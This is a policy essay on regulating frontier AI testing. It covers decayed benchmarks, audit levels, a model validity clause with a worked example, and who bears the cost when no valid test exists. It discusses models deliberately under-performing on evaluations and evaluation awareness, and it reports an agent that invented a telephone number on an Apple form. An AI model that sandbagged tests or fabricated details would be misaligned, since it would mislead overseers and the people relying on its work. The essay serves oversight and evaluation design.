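In January 2026 they thought only Level 1 was achievable. They expected Level 2 to follow by mid-year and thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the broadest audit scope its authors know of in the literature.

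For a drafter concerned about stale tests, the important step is from Level 1 to Level 2, because Level 2 adds checks that bear directly on validity. At Level 1, auditors largely take the company's word for what it did. Fortune (2026) compares this level to the outside evaluations that AI companies already commission, so requiring it would mostly affect companies that do not commission any. At Level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, check that the model they examined is the one in use, and investigate whether the model is under-performing on purpose.

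Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it fails, and they would check the fastest-changing parts of a company most often.

Governments have started to require audits but have not specified the audit level. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, the duty will apply to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). A Level 2 audit could therefore cost a company about as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation.

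The Illinois audit covers compliance, which may be a weakness. If complying means following the developer's published framework, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the company ran every test in it, including any that are saturated. Much will depend on whether auditors and the state's attorney general think they should question the tests themselves.

Other states are working on rules for who may audit AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that California has enacted versions of SB 813 and AB 1405. The state will convene working groups to set standards for outside verifiers, and anyone offering AI audits there must register first. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system.

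Companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 also promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies or what counts as independent, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different assessments. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. She also mentions a new certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly testing.

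An audit becomes a formality when the company sets a narrow scope or hires a firm that helped design the controls under review. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype with a useful safeguard, in which auditors give their lowest rating when they lack enough access to judge. The weakest stage of the assessment determines the overall rating, so a company that withheld its test records could not make up for it with good marks elsewhere.

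### A model clause and two years of use

A drafter can combine the best parts of these proposals in one short clause. The wording below is illustrative.

1. **Risk named.** The developer must name the risk that the test measures and the decision that rests on the result.
2. **Validity evidence.** The developer must file evidence that the result supports this decision for the current model. The file must include the results for each question and a comparison with something outside the test.
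3. **Known limits.** The developer must state the scores, models and conditions for which the evidence holds, and any assumption that it cannot justify.
4. **Trigger for review.** The regulator must review the test every six months. It must also do so within 30 days if a model scores so high that its successor could not fail, if questions leak, or if new evidence contradicts the file.
5. **Consequence of failure.** If the test fails the review, no later decision may rest on it. Until the regulator accepts a replacement, the developer must treat each new model as though it had failed.

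Suppose a developer uses a test of 400 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The named risk is that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. A new model may keep the safeguards that the regulator approved for the previous one if its score is no more than 10 points higher.

The developer files a study as evidence of validity. In it, people without laboratory training attempted a harmless exercise with help from various models. They completed noticeably more steps with each 10-point rise in a model's score. The developer lists as a known limit that the models in the study scored between 30% and 80%, so nobody knows what a 10-point difference means outside that range.

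The table compares what happens under the 10-point rule alone with what happens when the clause applies too.

| Month | Result | With the 10-point rule alone | With the clause as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model A scores 42% | The regulator approves A's safeguards | The same |
| 6 | Model B scores 43% | B keeps A's safeguards | The same |
| 11 | Model C scores 78% | C needs stronger safeguards | The same |
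| 16 | Model D scores 93% | D needs stronger safeguards again | The same, and the regulator reviews the test and withdraws it |
| 19 | Model E scores 95% | E keeps D's safeguards | E needs stronger safeguards, or must wait |
| 24 | On a harder test, D scores 41% and E scores 63% | Nobody runs the harder test | The regulator accepts the new test, which confirms that E is much more capable |

In month 6 the test is valid and the pass is informative. The margin of error on the difference between A and B is about 7 points, so B is unlikely to be more than 8 points better. The test also works in month 11, when it detects a large jump in ability.

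Once Model D has scored 93%, no successor can beat it by more than 7 points, so every successor will pass the 10-point rule however dangerous it is. Without the clause, the developer could report E's result accurately, meet its legal duty and release a much more capable model with safeguards the regulator had approved for a weaker one.

The withdrawal can be partial. The results for A, B and C remain valid, because none of those models scored near the maximum. The regulator could also keep accepting the test for small models that score well below 80%, which fits San Joaquin and colleagues' advice to draw up lists for particular contexts.

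The harder test needs its own evidence of validity, since a 10-point difference on it may not mean what it meant on the old test. The developer should run both tests on at least C and D, so that the regulator can see how the old scores relate to the new ones. The regulator should decide whether to accept the replacement, because a developer that faces strict treatment until then has an incentive to find a new test quickly and to choose an easy one.

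Under the clause, the developer of E must either delay its release or use stronger safeguards for five months, which would have been unnecessary if the new test had shown D and E to be equally capable. The regulator could shorten the wait by requiring work on a replacement test as soon as a model scores 75%. In this example, that would have given the developer the eight months between models C and E to work on it.

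The review interval should depend on the test. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that evidence goes out of date at different speeds for different systems, so six months is best treated as a maximum. Small changes to a model should not restart the whole process. *R-BED* (2026) describes a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the components it depends on, a review date and the events that would invalidate it. When a component changes, the register shows whether the developer needs to do nothing, have somebody review the evidence, or test again.

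### When validity evidence becomes a formality

The strongest objection to requiring evidence of validity is that a developer can file it with as little thought as the original test result. If the regulator then asks for a review of that evidence, the review can become routine too, as can every further layer of review. Extra layers could even make things worse, because a thick file may reassure an official more than a thin one.

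A small example is the questionnaire in Ghosh and colleagues' paper on AILuminate, which covers how the benchmark could fail and what its makers have done about it. Many entries are dated 30 January 2015, five years before MLCommons existed. The year is presumably a slip for 2025 and does no harm, but it got into a paper with dozens of contributors. Yet the makers also made useful admissions in the questionnaire, including that they had not compared their test prompts with prompts from a system in real use. A form can therefore be valuable even if people fill in parts of it mechanically, as long as "no" is an acceptable answer.

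A regulator can end the series of reviews at any check that could contradict the file and whose result the developer does not control. Several checks meet that description to some degree.

**Outside reviewers** are the most familiar answer and, by themselves, the weakest. They help most when the company does not choose or pay them and someone rechecks their work, as in the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American company auditors since the Enron scandal. Among other methods, it would have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the regulator repeated one Level 2 audit in ten, the average cost per audit would rise by about $100,000. If the two auditors disagreed, at least one would have made a mistake, but they might agree only because both had relied on the same outdated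 test.

With **raw test samples**, a regulator can read randomly chosen questions alongside the model's answers and marks instead of relying on a summary. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, a random sample of ten has a 97% chance of including at least one broken task (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If only 5% are broken, the chance is 40%. A few hours of expert reading would therefore expose a common fault but could easily miss a rare one. It would not show that a model had deliberately under-performed, and it would reveal missing topics only if the expert knew what to look for. Samples from biology tests may also contain dangerous information, so officials would have to read them in a secure setting.

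**Known bad models** provide a check that is harder to fake. MLCommons ran AILuminate on an older model with less safety training to show how difficult the benchmark was. A regulator could do something similar with models it knows to be dangerous, such as versions without safeguards that have had extra training in the relevant skill. In the invented example from the start, the sound test passes 10% of dangerous models and the decayed one passes 85%. If the regulator runs a test on just five dangerous models, two or more will pass about 8% of the time if the test is sound, and almost always if it has decayed. But these models are dangerous in ways that somebody already understands, so the check may not show whether the test would catch a new model that is dangerous in a different way or better at hiding it.

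**Comparison with real outcomes** is the best evidence where it exists, because paperwork does not affect outcomes such as how much fuel a car burns. For common harms, such as bad medical advice, a regulator could compare test scores with complaints or with a sample of real conversations. For catastrophes, the closest substitute is an experiment like the one in the model clause, in which people attempt a harmless version of the dangerous task with and without the AI model. These experiments are too slow and expensive to repeat for every release, but a developer could use one to check a cheaper test that it runs often.

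A drafter with a limited budget should prioritize testing with known bad models and checking a random sample of raw results over adding another layer of review. Both are cheap, and either could expose a developer who has no evidence on file. They work best for misuse, where a regulator can find out what a dangerous model looks like and what a human attacker would need. Building a known bad model or a harmless trial is much harder for loss of control, because the danger lies in what a model might do without human help.

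## Deciding what to do when no valid test exists

A regulator can withdraw an invalid test in a day, but researchers may need months to build a replacement, and the duty to test continues in the meantime. The model clause in the previous section fills this gap by treating each new AI system as though it had failed the test. This is one of five possible defaults, and a drafter can combine some of them.

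| Option | What speaks for it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Run the old test and label the result uninformative | It is cheap and continues the series of scores | People repeat the score without the label |
| Report that the risk could not be determined | It is honest | Nothing happens unless the law attaches a consequence |
| Presume that the risk is present and apply safeguards | It protects the public while nobody knows | Developers and users pay even if the model is safe |
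| Substitute other evidence | It may reveal abilities that the test missed | It is slow, and better at finding danger than ruling it out |
| Suspend the duty until a test exists | It ends spending on a useless exercise | The regulator may lose its access and records |

### Keeping the old test or admitting ignorance

A test that can no longer show that a model is safe may still be worth running. If one model scores 95% and its successor scores 60%, the drop could reveal a faulty set-up, a change in what the model refuses to do, or deliberate under-performance. The test may still be valid for smaller developers' models that score well below the maximum. But officials, journalists and customers may repeat the score without the warning that it doesn't show the model is safe. A regulator can reduce this risk by accepting the score in a confidential file and forbidding the developer to cite it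 publicly as evidence of safety.

Reporting that the risk is undetermined avoids the misleading number. In the earlier invented example, an official who reads such a report should leave the estimated chance of danger at 20%. But suppose a finding of danger requires a developer to add expensive safeguards, while a finding of "undetermined" requires nothing. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous can then save money by not finding out.

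Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, closed this loophole in its 2025 version. It required stronger protections if a model reached a danger threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one.

### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its stronger package of protections, called ASL-3, without knowing whether the model needed them, as its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains. The protections guard against theft of the model and its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to conclude that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Opus 4 did clearly better on important evaluations. They could still show that it was more capable, but they could not show that it was safe without ASL-3,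 so Anthropic could no longer rule out the need.

As a precaution, Anthropic added classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time. These required a moderate amount of extra computing and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which would slow a thief trying to copy the very large file that contains the model. The company reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

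OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, that is, as able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the company made the same presumption about gpt-5-thinking.

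The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biological and nuclear threats, praised OpenAI's decision. NTI's *Risky Business* calls this kind of precaution essential and recommends it to other developers. But both decisions were voluntary. Each company judged for itself when its evidence was too weak, which safeguards were enough, and when it could stop applying them.

### What the companies do now

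In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It no longer defines future safety levels by fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid, and it says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, which outsiders should ideally judge.

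Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of such an argument. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The section also lists ways the argument could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An argument of this kind can draw on more evidence than a test score, but it is harder for an outsider to check. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. GovAI thinks being honest about such limits is better than retaining commitments that a company won't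 follow, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic has also found it harder to rule out that its models have crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but called the assessment more subjective than it would like and supplemented it with a report on sabotage risks (Anthropic, 2026). In November Anthropic declared that it had met the current version of this threshold, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. It based that decision on what it expected from future models, according to a securities filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. A company can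 therefore presume a risk before any model passes or fails a test for it.

A presumption protects people only if the safeguards are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors rather than the public (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). That number does not indicate how many exchanges concerned biology. Still, a regulator who accepts safeguards in place of a test should check that they are running everywhere people use the model.

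Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the "High" danger level before releasing it, and those of a model at the "Critical" level while still developing it. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after finding that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead.

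OpenAI kept testing Astra after that first warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September the company had enough evidence to conclude that the model met the Critical threshold. This is a good reason to combine a presumption with continued testing, since the company could apply safeguards early and then find out whether it needed them.

OpenAI is also moving towards arguments for safety. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The paper describes a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation, as an aspiration. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, staff use and public release.

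### Open-world evaluations

When a benchmark fails, people can watch a model attempt a real task instead. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) use "open-world evaluation" to mean a long, realistic task that testers run once or a few times and judge mainly by reading the logs. Testers may step in if the model meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they want to measure.

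They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate ability. Developers can train on any task precise enough for a computer to mark, which can inflate scores. Scores can also be too low, for example if a model fails because a website asks it to prove that it is human.

For their first experiment, the team asked an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about whether the agent could handle the certificates, privacy policy, forms and review. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four times because of Apple's rules, the team's own approval step or a software crash, and once because the agent had lost track of its login details.

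The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. Without prompting, it found a way to cut the cost of these checks from $35 to $3 an hour.

The logs showed problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent invented a telephone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help earlier when it couldn't find its login details. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because agents might soon be able to flood the store with apps.

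When an open-world evaluation is used to meet a testing duty, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A success shows that the model can do the task, even if it knew it was being tested, as this agent did because the team had told it. But a model that fails three independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level, and a model that was deliberately holding back would fail every time. Kapoor and colleagues also caution that so few runs cannot reliably rank models. A regulator could use a success to require safeguards, but a few failures would be a poor reason to remove them.

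Testers also cannot let a model attempt a real catastrophe. Even a contained test can go wrong, as the Hugging Face incident showed. For the worst risks, testers have to use a harmless substitute, and somebody then has to show that it is a good stand-in.

A regulator who accepts an open-world evaluation should ask for the logs, a record of every human intervention, the cost, and a statement of what success would show. Kapoor and colleagues recommend all four, and found that almost every earlier published evaluation lacked at least one important element of good reporting.

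### Trials, staged release and incidents

Trials with human participants measure more directly whether a model helps people do something dangerous, but small trials can easily miss an effect. Suppose 50 people attempt a harmless laboratory exercise without the model and 50 attempt it with the model. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second succeed, the model may have doubled the success rate. But the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point difference could well be chance. The trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Readers of a trial that "found no significant effect" therefore need to know how large an effect it could have detected.

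In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. This reveals common faults and limits the damage they do, but it provides much weaker evidence about rare attackers. If one member of the public in 100,000 would try to use the model for a biological attack, a first group of 5,000 ordinary users would contain 0.05 such people on average, and a group vetted by the developer would probably contain even fewer. A first month without incidents would therefore provide almost no evidence about that risk.

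Incident data have the same limitation, because a regulator cannot wait for catastrophes and then count them. Reports of near misses, such as an attack that a filter stopped at the last moment, provide more cases to learn from, but the number of reports also depends on how hard each developer looks for them.

### Should the law require immature tests?

Some companies have argued that the science is too young to justify parts of a testing duty. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, calls AI evaluation science and standards "nascent". It says that few outsiders are qualified to assess these risks and that nobody has established how to judge whether their tests are valid. It concludes that the EU's Code should encourage outside assessment but not require it.

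The submission accepts that the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models, so its argument is narrower than a case against all testing. The argument is also partly legal, because a recital to the Act allows internal or external testing. The drafters kept outside assessment in the final Code but exempted developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, agree that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation but draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments should therefore adopt policies that generate evidence. They favour outside evaluations, legal protection for the people who carry them out, and a system for reporting harm after release, though they do not endorse any particular bill. Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, worried about the influence of large American companies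 on the same EU draft, and warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the Code could end up merely approving what those companies already did.

Industry is also divided. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to strengthen public institutions that test models before release, and says the search for perfect rules should not delay good ones.

The submission's best argument is that a law requiring constant testing with a bad method could delay a good one by using up resources. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. The company originally repeated its evaluations every three months, but changed the interval to six months in October 2024 because frequent testing had left staff less able to run thorough tests and improve their methods. This is a reason to require fewer and better tests, but it doesn't justify removing the duty to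 test.

The submission also includes a request that the EU make near-miss reporting voluntary, which makes it less persuasive as a whole. If tests are too immature to rely on, a regulator needs more evidence of other kinds, and near-miss reports are among the few sources available.

A standing duty to test preserves things that a regulator would find hard to rebuild: evaluators' access to models, developers' records that somebody can re-examine with a better method, and officials' power to act once a test works. There is weaker evidence for supporters' claim that a duty also creates demand for better tests. Europe's old laboratory test for cars was compulsory, but that did little to improve it because carmakers benefited from its faults. A duty is likely to create demand for a better test only if relying on a bad one leaves the developer worse off.

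Suspending the duty would spare developers that expense and prevent anyone from taking a meaningless pass as evidence of safety. It makes most sense for minor harms, because waiting does little damage. But someone must decide when an adequate test exists, and if developers have the most expertise, they can keep arguing that none does. A drafter who allows suspension should limit it to one risk, keep the duties to retain records and give evaluators access, and set a date on which the suspension ends unless the regulator renews it and explains why.

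### False assurance or no assurance

Whether a misleading test is worse than no test depends on what people do with the result. In the earlier example, a regulator who accepts at most a 5% chance of danger would require safeguards if there were no test, and should still require them after a pass on the decayed test. But a regulator who thinks the test is still sound will put the chance at 2.7% and let the model through without safeguards. The pass does harm because the regulator would have required safeguards without it. If the regulator had planned to let every model through anyway, the pass would have done no additional harm.

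No study appears to compare AI regulators who received misleading test results with those who received no results. An imperfect parallel is medical screening, which sometimes gives a clean result to a person who is ill. In a 2000 review, Petticrew and colleagues found some evidence that these errors delayed the diagnosis of breast and cervical cancer, but the size of the effect was difficult to establish. The parallel is limited because a patient with symptoms can go back to a doctor, whereas there may be no warning before somebody misuses a dangerous model.

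New York's audit law is evidence that a flawed duty can also be useful, because without it researchers would have had no published audits in which to find the gaps in the data. This suggests keeping the filing requirement but forbidding anyone to relax a safeguard because a system passed a discredited test.

### Who pays for not knowing

The default decides who bears the cost while nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a developer wants to release a model when the only test for biological misuse has just been found invalid. The regulator estimates a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If it is dangerous and has no safeguards, the expected harm to the public is $1 billion. Safeguards would prevent 90% of that harm but would cost the developer $30 million and legitimate users, mostly biologists, $10 million in blocked work.

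| Default | Cost to developer | Cost to legitimate users | Expected harm to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report "undetermined", with no further consequence | $0 | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Presume danger and apply safeguards | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| Suspend the duty | $0 | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |

With these figures, presuming danger is by far the cheapest choice overall, although it costs the developer the most. The regulator can make this choice without knowing the exact chance that the model is dangerous. Safeguards cost $40 million and prevent $900 million of harm if it is, so they are worth having whenever that chance exceeds about 4.4% (40 / 900). For a less serious harm of $100 million, the threshold would be 44%, and presuming danger would be wasteful.

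Reporting that a risk is "undetermined" and suspending the duty to test are equally burdensome at first, but they differ once a valid test arrives. If the developer has reported the risk as undetermined, the regulator has a file on the model and the developer's duty is still unmet, so the regulator can require the developer to run the new test. If the duty was suspended, the model may already have been on sale for a year with no file, and the revived duty might cover only later models unless the law provides otherwise.

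The default also affects whether the developer wants a valid test. Suppose a test that would settle the question costs $5 million to build. If the regulator presumes danger, the test gives the developer an 80% chance of showing that its model is safe and avoiding the $30 million bill for safeguards, an expected saving of $24 million. Under either of the other defaults, the developer would pay $5 million for the test and face a 20% chance of spending $30 million on safeguards, so it would be better off financially if nobody built the test.
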